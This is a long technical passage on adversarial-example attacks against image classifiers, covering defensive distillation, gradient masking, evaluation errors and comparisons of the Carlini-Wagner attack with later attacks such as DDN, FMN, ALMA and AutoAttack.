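A high temperature flattens the probabilities. In the earlier cat, dog and ship example, the logits 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at $T=1$, but about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at $T=100$. To output 0.844 for "cat" at $T=100$, the network must produce logits of 300, 100 and 0. Training favors confident outputs, so it increases the logits by about a factor of $T$.

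Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by computing the $L_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) for each image. The mean was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at $T=100$.

At $T=1$, these large logits are no longer scaled down. With logits of 300, 100 and 0, the probability of "dog" is about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability as 0. Raising the dog logit from 100 to 110 still gives 0. The gradient of this probability also rounds to 0, so an attack that relies on it cannot use it to choose how to change the input.

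Changing the temperature of a finished network only rescales its logits, so no label changes. Switching from $T=100$ to $T=1$ therefore can't move a decision boundary or remove an adversarial example, but it does make adversarial examples harder to find for an attack that uses the probabilities.

In the original tests on MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$. Carlini and Wagner saw the same rapid decline when they ran JSMA. Their own three attacks reached the target on every image at $T=100$, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The near-zero correlation between temperature and distance mentioned earlier comes from the MNIST tests, where a higher temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

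L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities all failed because they ran into zero gradients, though not every earlier attack failed for this reason. Switching L-BFGS to Carlini and Wagner's logit objective fixed it, and they point out that dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax would also work.

The version of JSMA that uses logits avoids the rounding but gives every class equal weight. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the change, although the least likely class has no chance of becoming the predicted class. Distillation enlarges such irrelevant differences. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner that overcame this problem by dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the gradients.

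Only the fast gradient sign method still failed after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues later repeated the test on 100 images. The network classified 95% of them correctly under the original attack, but only 1% once the attack used logits. Under the newer attack APGD, the network classified 99% correctly when APGD used cross-entropy and none when it used a loss based on logits.

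### Did distillation add any robustness?

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. They say their $L_0$ and $L_2$ attacks did slightly worse on distilled networks, while their $L_\infty$ attack did about equally well. The table compares the attacks' mean distances for a random target.

| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
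| $L_0$ | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| $L_0$ | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| $L_2$ | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| $L_2$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| $L_\infty$ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| $L_\infty$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Their description fits MNIST but not CIFAR-10, where the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances nearly doubled. For the hardest targets, the $L_\infty$ distance doubled from 0.019 to 0.038. For the easiest targets it apparently fell from 0.0092 to 0.002, but this is probably a misprint. Any change to a saved image must be at least about 0.004, so a mean of 0.002 would mean that about half the images needed no change.

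The defence is still weak on CIFAR-10 despite the increase in distance, because an $L_2$ distance of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by less than three steps of 1/255, which is hard to see. The distances are also upper bounds, so part of the increase could come from a less effective search on the distilled network. But the figures don't support the claim that the defence adds almost no robustness on CIFAR-10. The temperature test doesn't resolve this either, because Carlini and Wagner ran it only on MNIST.

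### Zero gradients without a defence

Ordinary training can cause the same rounding. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports tests on networks that classify bubbles on a ballot as filled in or blank. None of the networks had a defence, but many attacks on two of them began with a gradient of exactly zero.

For one image, a network gave the correct class a logit of 49.2 and the other class −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about $3\times10^{-43}$, but it came out as 0, and the gradient of the cross-entropy was also 0. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the wrong class had a probability of about $10^{-16}$, and the gradient was nonzero. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign can still work when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is zero.

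The next table shows the share of images that two of these networks still classified correctly under APGD. Both have the same design, but one was trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, and the other was also trained on ambiguous marks. The logit loss is the difference between the two logits, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack without κ.

| Training images | Loss | $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
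|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks | logit | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Ambiguous marks too | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Ambiguous marks too | logit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a bound of 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so 100% accuracy is impossible against a working attack. At 4/255, fixing the loss removed all of the second network's apparent robustness but didn't change the result for the first. So even a badly broken attack can give an accuracy figure that a better attack doesn't lower.

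### Gradients that break earlier in the network

A logit loss avoids rounding in the softmax, but it can't repair a gradient that breaks before the logits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can do this:

- It contains a step with no useful derivative. If a defence rounds pixels to 16 levels, moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 leaves the rounded value at 0.533, so the gradient is zero. The remedy is to round as usual when computing the output, but to ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.
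- It makes random changes each time it runs, so a single gradient may be misleading. The remedy is to average the gradient over many runs.
- It passes the image through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient extremely small or large. The remedy is a change of variables that avoids this chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. All nine teams had access to the Carlini-Wagner loss, so having a strong published attack is not enough to avoid mistaking a failed search for robustness. The attacker also has to adapt the attack to the defence.

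### Too few steps and a badly chosen weight

An attack with correct gradients can also fail because it takes too few steps for its learning rate. In the linear example, the nearest adversarial example needs pixel changes of 1.2 and 1.6. Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 moves each variable by about 0.01 per step while the gradient stays steady. After 50 steps (ignoring the change of variables), neither pixel has moved by more than about 0.5, and the target class still trails by about 6.5. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so a larger penalty weight $c$ doesn't make the steps larger, and the search would fail at every $c$.

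A fixed weight that is too small also makes the attack fail, however many steps it runs, as in the linear example with $c=0.4$.

A weight that is too large can produce an adversarial example too far from the original image. In the earlier example of plain gradient descent with $c=80$, the first step overshoots to a distance of 4, and 20 steps later the perturbed image is still about 2.7 from the original. An evaluator who stopped there and used a bound of 2.5 would count the original as resistant, although it has an adversarial example at distance 2.

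Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated several published defences to see how much such errors matter. The original evaluations mostly used PGD, but the Carlini-Wagner attack can have the same problems. Each percentage in the table is the share of 100 test images that the network classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Main problem with the first attack | First attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
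| An ensemble trained for diversity | only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| A network that keeps only its strongest signals | erratic gradients | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | a single random gradient per step | 32% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | ran on the network without compression | 74% | 1% |

For the ensemble, running 100 steps was enough. The second and third defences needed more steps, averaged gradients and a correction to the code.

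### Faulty code

The code error was that PGD returned the last image of its run even if an earlier one had fooled the network. On the random-transformation defence, this discarded an adversarial example for 33% of the images. Pintor and colleagues found the same error in the PGD programs of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks. Carlini's program for the $L_2$ attack avoids it by keeping the successful image nearest to the original.

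Zimmermann and colleagues found a different kind of error in the evaluation of a defence with a reported accuracy of 60% under attack. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using averages over a set of images. The evaluators should have frozen these averages but let them change during the attack, so the network they attacked behaved differently from the one they meant to test. After freezing the averages and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 1% or less.

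In another evaluation, the attack program worked, but the evaluators gave it the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack moved the image away from the wrong label and sometimes caused the network to classify it correctly.

### Comparing the attack with the true minimum

Local minima are harder to detect, because they can occur even when the gradients are correct, the code is sound and the run is long enough. Measuring how often they affect the attack requires the true minimum distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, computed this distance for a small MNIST network with the complete verifier Reluplex.

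The network had three layers of 24 hidden neurons and was 97% accurate. The experiment used ten test images and tried each of the nine wrong labels as the target, which gave 90 cases. It repeated these cases on an adversarially trained version of the network, and measured distance in both $L_\infty$ and $L_1$, the sum of all absolute changes.

In each case they first ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and used its distance as the upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Reluplex then searched for an adversarial example within half that distance. They lowered the upper limit if it found one and raised the lower limit if it proved that none existed. They kept halving the range until the limits were less than 0.001 apart, which takes about six rounds for an attack distance of 0.042.

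Many runs hit the time limit before the range was narrow enough. These are the results for the runs that finished:

| Network | Distance | Runs finished | Attack's mean distance | True mean minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $L_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | $L_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | $L_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
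| Adversarially trained | $L_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack's distance was therefore about 12% too large on average under $L_\infty$ and 6% under $L_1$. Carlini and colleagues disregard the 35% figure because only six runs finished. The 6% figure is the average of the percentages for individual cases, while the mean distances differ by only about 1%, so the largest relative errors must have occurred mostly where the distances were short.

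The runs that Reluplex finished may not represent the rest. On the ordinary network under $L_\infty$, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the finished runs but 0.063 over all 90, so Reluplex mostly finished the cases with nearby adversarial examples. The unfinished runs give only a lower limit on the attack's error, since a longer search might have found a closer adversarial example.

Some errors were much larger than the 12% average. In many of these cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. If the attack returns an example at 0.050 and the true minimum is 40% lower, an adversarial example exists at 0.030, and the attack fails on that image at any bound between the two distances.

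When the attack's error on an image was large for one target, it was often large for many other targets too. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum was 21% to 47% below the attack's distance, depending on the target. The 90 cases are therefore not independent, and a different choice of ten images could have given a noticeably different average.

In the most extreme cases, descent from the original image first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended in a worse local minimum. Starting with a small step towards the nearest example solved the problem, but an attacker doesn't know that direction. Starting with random steps didn't help much, which casts some doubt on the random restarts in the 2016 attack, since they rely on some starting point leading to a better minimum.

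### What the small network can show

In the same runs, Reluplex proved the minimum distance on both networks for 35 of the $L_\infty$ cases. Adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a 4.2-fold increase. In seven of the 35 cases, the minimum distance fell, by an average of 12.8%, so the defence made some attacks slightly easier.

The Carlini-Wagner attack alone would have produced nearly the same result for these cases, an increase from 0.042 to 0.18. Its average error was about the same on both networks, at 12% and 11%. Adversarial training had moved the adversarial examples further from the original inputs, whereas distillation had mainly made them harder for the older attacks to find.

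Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence which fails on large networks will probably fail on small ones too, so a verifier can help reject it by exposing the failure on a small network. A good result there is less informative, because a defence that works on a network with 72 hidden neurons may not work on one with thousands.

The same limit applies to the attack's 12% error. A larger network may have more local minima, or its many pixels and neurons may offer more ways around them, and we can't tell from the study which effect is stronger. The study also covered only networks with usable gradients. The attack's error could be far larger on a defence that disrupts gradients, and there the evaluator needs a warning that the search has failed.

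### Checking for missed inputs

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) collects checks that can reveal a failed search. The simplest is to remove the norm bound. A working attack must then succeed on every image, since it could replace the image with one from another class. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no norm bound, so any failure at κ = 0 is a fault in the search, provided that some valid image has the target label.

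An attack that reaches 100% success may still return examples that are too far away. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distances of an unbounded attack and plotting the success rate against the bound. A minimum-distance attack needs only one run per image for this plot, since the evaluator can count how many distances fall within each bound. The curve must also be consistent with known limits. On MNIST, for example, the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so a median minimum distance above 9 would be impossible.

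A fixed-budget attack should never do worse when the bound grows. The second ballot network failed this check under cross-entropy, because its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the bound grew. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a similar test on defences that compress images. With a large bound and 400 steps of PGD, only one defence still appeared robust, which the paper attributes to masked gradients. It treats the other defences' failure at large bounds as evidence that their robustness at small bounds is genuine. This evidence is fairly weak, because an attack can find a distant adversarial example and still miss a nearer one.

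Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on six well-known robust networks and found failures on two to ten of the ten images tested for each network. They call the published evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the attack gets stuck on these networks, but they don't show that it misses adversarial examples within the published bound of 8/255.

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same and, for the Carlini-Wagner attack, that the distances do too. Pintor and colleagues automate a related check by flagging a run if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss. Neither check can detect a local minimum, where the loss has stopped falling. To address local minima, the 2019 guide recommends using at least ten random starting points and separately searching through a few hundred thousand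 random images.

If any other attack finds an adversarial example within the bound on an image where the main attack failed, that image is a missed input. The 2019 guide suggests trying attacks that use no gradients, as well as high-confidence examples from a similar undefended network. Both should succeed less often than a direct attack, and transferred examples within the bound must fail if the defence is as robust as it appears. Carlini and Wagner's examples did transfer to the distilled network, but at a margin of κ = 40 they may lie far outside a small bound, and only examples within the bound prove a missed input.

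Evaluators need to make these comparisons image by image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another fools images 41 to 90. Separately, they give robust accuracy estimates of 40% and 50%, but only 10 images withstand both attacks.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack on a problem with a known answer. For each image, they sample random points well inside the norm bound and others exactly at the bound, then replace only the network's last layer with one trained to separate the two groups. The original image belongs to the inner group, so every point sampled at the bound is now an adversarial example. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support a claim about the original network.

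The test also scales the new layer's logits to the original range, because a weak attack might otherwise avoid the rounding problems it had on the original model. A purely random search serves as a control. If it also succeeds, the planted examples are too easy to find and the test provides little information about the attack.

An attack passed if it succeeded on at least 95% of images. The test rejected the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 defences, all of which stronger attacks have since broken. The attack on the network with unfrozen averages succeeded on only 4% of images before the repair and on all of them after it. One of the two flawed evaluations that passed was the one with the wrong labels. The test can't catch that error, because the new network always classifies the original image correctly. The other passed because random search already succeeded more than 75% of the time.

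No set of checks can establish that an image is resistant. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of misleading gradients, including a failed unbounded attack and single-step attacks that beat iterative ones, but said the list might be incomplete. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs.

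On 100 ImageNet classes with a bound of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. They recommend adding this averaging to the checks, but warn that it may still miss some cases. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 review, still lists the problem as unsettled, with no single procedure that covers deterministic models, randomised models and newer kinds of system.

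## How the attack compares with later attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack returns a distance, which an evaluator can use to estimate how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example. PGD gives a yes or no answer to whether the image has an adversarial example within one chosen distance ε.

A perfect minimum-distance attack would also show whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget, and a perfect fixed-budget attack could find the minimum distance if run at several budgets. Cinà and colleagues use fixed-budget attacks this way, running them ten times per image. Under $L_2$ they start with a budget of ε = 1, halve it after a success or double it after a failure, and switch to binary search once they have seen both. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.3, a perfect attack succeeds at 1 and 0.5, fails at 0.25 and succeeds at 0.375. After ten runs, the evaluator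 knows the distance to within 0.002. However, each run gets only about a tenth of the steps.

In 2019, Zhang, Chang and colleagues compared fixed-budget attacks with minimum-distance attacks. Fixed-budget attacks were already fast and successful. Minimum-distance attacks were either inaccurate, like DeepFool, or slow, like Carlini-Wagner, which the researchers called the most accurate minimum-distance attack. Carlini-Wagner's successors mostly try to match its accuracy in far fewer steps.

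### Robust accuracy as a curve

Suppose an attack has found a distance $d_i$ for each of $N$ images, with $d_i=0$ for any image that the network already misclassifies. The robust accuracy at every bound follows at once:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with } d_i>\varepsilon}{N}$$

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, count this as a main advantage of minimum-distance attacks.

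The ranking of two networks by robust accuracy can change with ε, and testing at a single value doesn't show this. For example, five images might have minimum distances of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 on network A, and 0.2, 0.4, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 on network B. At ε = 0.5, robust accuracy is 100% for A and 60% for B. At ε = 1, it is 0% for A and 60% for B.

The curves of real networks can cross too. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) measured such curves for 30 robust networks. On CIFAR-10, at the usual $L_2$ bound of 0.5, one network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy under attack, while another trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%. At larger bounds the second network is more accurate, and the area under its curve is slightly larger.

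Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks at ten different bounds. Under $L_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places, and under $L_\infty$ all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two. They propose ranking networks by the area under the curve instead, which removes the choice of ε but gives weight to large changes that some users may not care about. Someone worried only about changes up to 0.5 should still prefer the network with 71.1%.

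An attack's distances are upper bounds on the true ones, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve, and further searching can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues therefore save computation by rejecting a new defence without a longer run if a short run already gives a curve below that of an established defence. This is sensible, but it assumes that a stronger attack would not also lower the established defence's curve.

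### DDN

Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN, is an $L_2$ attack that has no penalty weight. It keeps the distance out of the loss altogether and controls it separately:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and rescale it to a set length, so that only its direction matters.
2. Add this step to the perturbation.
3. Raise the permitted distance ε by 5% if the last image was not adversarial, or lower it by 5% if it was.
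4. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε, then clip and round the pixels.

In the earlier linear example, where the boundary is at distance 2, ε starts at 1 and passes the boundary after 15 steps, at 2.079. The image then crosses back and forth. Each reduction and increase together multiply the distance by $0.95\times1.05=0.9975$, so after 30 more steps the attack has found an adversarial example at distance 2.002.

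Rescaling deals with very small gradients, though not with those that have rounded to exactly zero.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm* reports an untargeted comparison with two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The full version uses nine weights and up to 10,000 steps per weight, with early stopping. The short version uses one weight and 100 steps, and is tuned for each dataset. The table gives mean $L_2$ distances, with success rates where they were below 100%.

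| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, full | Gradients it used | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.592 (99.4%) | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.173 (99.8%) | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.986 | 0.383 (99.6%) | 0.362 |

DDN with 100 steps took under ten minutes on 1,000 ImageNet images, while the full Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours.

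The evidence that DDN also finds closer examples is weaker. On MNIST, the full Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better. It was also better in a targeted test on CIFAR-10 that tried all nine wrong labels for each image, with a mean distance of 0.280 against 0.287. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.469 is suspiciously high. Carlini and Wagner reported a mean of 0.32 for the easiest of 100 targets, and an untargeted attack can reach any of those targets. The images and the code differed, but the attack can evidently do better on ImageNet than it did in this test.

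Carlini-Wagner and DDN also fail on different images. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy at an $L_2$ bound of 1.5 was 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 69.9% under DDN. Robust accuracy fell to 67.3% when each image was evaluated with the closest adversarial example found by Carlini-Wagner, DDN or DeepFool.

### FMN and ALMA

DDN works only for $L_2$. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues extended the idea to $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ in their fast minimum-norm attack, FMN. FMN replaces cross-entropy with the logit difference and allows the perturbation to be shorter than ε, whereas DDN always stretches it to that length. Under the sparser norms, this stretching would limit how the attack can explore nearby images.

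FMN also estimates ε from the slope. Until it has found an adversarial example, it sets

$$\varepsilon=\text{current distance}+\frac{\text{remaining deficit}}{\text{slope}}$$

In the linear example, the deficit is 10 and the steepest slope under $L_2$ is 5, so the first estimate is 2. Under $L_\infty$ the slope is 7 and the estimate is 10/7, or about 1.43. Both estimates are exact. On a nonlinear network the estimate will be inexact, so after its first success FMN shrinks ε whenever the image is adversarial and expands it whenever it isn't. These adjustments get smaller during the run, which lets the image settle near the boundary.

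ALMA, the method in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, keeps a weight on misclassification but adjusts it during a single run, so it needs no separate search over $c$. The textbook form of the idea minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+\frac{1}{2\rho}\max(\mu+\rho\,g(\delta),\,0)^2$$

After each minimisation, the attack changes the weight from $\mu$ to $\max(\mu+\rho g,0)$, where $\rho$ is a positive constant and $g$ is the amount by which the target trails (negative if it leads). The weight therefore grows while the attack is failing and shrinks once the target leads.

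With $\rho=0.08$ and $\mu=0$ at the start, the linear example runs like this:

| Round | Distance reached | Target trails by | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The distance approaches 2 and the weight approaches 0.8, the smallest successful $c$ in the Carlini-Wagner version of the same problem. Unlike the textbook method, ALMA updates the weight after every gradient step, so it needs the moving average described earlier to keep the weight steady.

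### The logit difference in fixed-budget attacks

Other researchers took the logit difference out of the Carlini-Wagner attack and put it into PGD. An untargeted version repeats the step

$$x'\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(x'+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\big(\max_{i\ne y}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_y\big)\Big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps the image valid and within ε of the original. The norm bound does the work of $c$, and the loss has no floor.

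Multiplying every logit by 10 does not change the sign of this gradient, so a moderate change of scale has no effect on the steps. Extreme scales can still cause numerical trouble. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness*, which introduced AutoAttack, therefore divides the difference by another one:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x')=-\frac{Z(x')_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z(x')_i}{Z(x')_{\pi_1}-Z(x')_{\pi_3}}$$

The denominator of this loss, called the difference-of-logits ratio, is the largest logit minus the third largest. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/3. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −20/30, so the loss is unchanged. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss is positive when the network misclassifies the image. It needs at least three classes, so it can't be applied to two-class networks like those that read ballots.

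AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step sizes. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the logit ratio. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest adversarial example, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks found no adversarial example.

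### What became of the margin

Most of these successors have no counterpart to κ.

| Attack | How it controls distance | Loss | Margin setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | penalty, with a search over $c$ | logit difference | κ |
| EAD | penalty, with a search over $c$ | logit difference | κ |
| MarginAttack | alternates moves to the boundary and back towards the original | logit difference | small offset |
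| DDN | sets the distance directly | cross-entropy | none |
| FMN | adapts a bound during the run | logit difference | none |
| ALMA | adapts a weight during the run | logit ratio | none |
| APGD | stays within a fixed ε | cross-entropy or logit ratio | none |

MarginAttack, by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, uses an offset that requires the wrong class to win by a small amount, so that the result does not land exactly on the boundary. This offset is mathematically the same as κ, and a user could raise it.

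An attacker can also give DDN, FMN or ALMA a margin without changing their code. The attacker subtracts κ from the target's logit in the network's last layer, so the altered network outputs the target label only where the original network gives it a lead of at least κ. The nearest adversarial example on the altered network is then the nearest one with that margin on the original.

### AttackBench

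Published comparisons of attacks usually use different networks, code and numbers of steps. Cinà and colleagues tried to remove these differences in AttackBench. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted. Each implementation was allowed at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. When an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark gives it zero gradients and keeps the best example found so far.

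Their score measures how close an attack comes to the best distance that any of the tested attacks found for each image. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the bound at which these best distances bring robust accuracy to zero, $A$ the area under the attack's own curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, $A^*$ the area under the best curve, and $R(0)$ the accuracy without an attack:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A}{R(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

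If the best distances for four images are 1, 1, 2 and 4, then $\varepsilon_0=4$ and $A^*=2$. An attack whose distances are always 20% larger than the best ones has $A=2.2$, because distances beyond 4 count as 4. Its score is 1.8/2, or 90%, so a score of 90% does not mean that distances are 10% too large.

The next table gives $L_2$ scores on five CIFAR-10 networks: an undefended network, one with a certified defence, one adversarially trained to resist unfamiliar attacks, one that keeps only its strongest signals, and one adversarially trained with extra data augmentation. The last column is the mean of the five scores. AdvLib is another attack library.

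| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified | Unfamiliar attacks | Strongest signals | Augmented | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
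| Carlini-Wagner, Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |

DDN ties for first place under $L_2$ at 92.9 with APGD, a fixed-budget attack that reached that score through the search over ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack comes close to DDN on the undefended and augmented networks but falls well behind on the certified one. ALMA has the highest score of these attacks on two networks but a lower mean than three of the Carlini-Wagner programs, so newer attacks are not always better.

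The choice of library matters more than the choice between DDN and the best Carlini-Wagner program. The five versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack span 17 points, while the best of them, AdvLib's, is 11 points behind DDN. Cinà and colleagues trace part of the spread to code that computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one. The Toolbox's version used about 1,500 backward passes and fewer than 500 forward ones. Results for the later attacks also vary by library. FMN's mean under $L_2$ is 90.8 in AdvLib and 53.9 in Foolbox.

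The choice of loss can matter as much. On ImageNet under $L_2$, the original APGD program scored 36.2 with cross-entropy, while AdvLib's version, which uses the logit ratio by default, scored 95.9.

Under $L_\infty$, the Carlini-Wagner attack is among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with a score of 62.5. That score is for the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Version 1.0 of the toolbox used the name for a different method with a fixed ε, and if the tested version still did, the score is weak evidence about the 2016 algorithm. AdvLib's version has a similar mean, 63.0, but its scores range from 0.6 on one network to 94.9 on another. It fooled the first network on every image, so the examples it returned must have been much too far from the originals.

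Jérôme Rony co-wrote AttackBench as well as DDN, ALMA and AdvLib. The benchmark is open, and ALMA's poor results suggest that his involvement did not bias the scores much.

### Does the limit on passes treat the attack fairly?

Carlini's default settings allow up to 90,000 steps, or 180,000 passes, 90 times AttackBench's limit. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten both the search over $c$ and the runs within it to fit this limit. One could reasonably object that they tested a much weaker attack than the one Carlini and Wagner designed.

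The limit can't explain all the poor results. Torchattacks' version stopped on average after 326 to 1,106 passes, depending on the network, so it left many of its allowed passes unused. On the undefended network, three of the libraries scored about 96 within the limit, so extra steps could barely raise their scores.

On harder networks, extra steps help the Carlini-Wagner attack a lot but may not be enough to match later attacks. Pintor and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with 1,000 forward passes and one setting for all images. The median $L_2$ distance was 5.15 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.42 for FMN. In the DDN comparison, the full Carlini-Wagner attack reached a median of 2.11 on the same defence. The images may have differed, but the full search apparently cut the distance by more than half, though it remained well above FMN's.

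So AttackBench is a fair test of which attack to run when computation is limited, but not of how close the Carlini-Wagner attack can get without that limit. The attack's weakness at 1,000 steps is consistent with how the top-ranked attacks work. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient, and none uses a fixed step size, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack has a fixed learning rate and divides its steps among several separate runs.

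### Combining attacks in 2026

No attack in AttackBench matched the best known distance on every image, so Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks. Their pool leaves out Carlini-Wagner but includes ALMA, DDN, FMN, a minimum-distance version of APGD, an $L_0$ attack called σ-zero, and two primal-dual methods that, like ALMA, adjust a weight during the run.

They used 17 of their 30 networks to decide how many passes to give each attack, always adding passes where the AttackBench score rose most per pass. They then tested the combinations on the other 13 networks. The table compares AutoAttack with the largest combination, which had 12,000 passes per image. The middle columns show the number of networks on which the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

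| Norm | Score over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at the standard ε | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $L_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the combination is clearly stronger under $L_2$ and slightly weaker under $L_\infty$, the norm most robustness research has focused on. The largest gain was on an ImageNet network whose accuracy at an $L_2$ bound of 3 fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.

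The comparison over the whole curve somewhat favours the combinations. AutoAttack does not return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten bounds per network and joined the points with straight lines. They also measured both methods against the best distances found by the pool they built the combinations from. The comparison at the standard ε has neither problem, although AutoAttack often used fewer passes there, averaging between 192 and 7,006 depending on the network.

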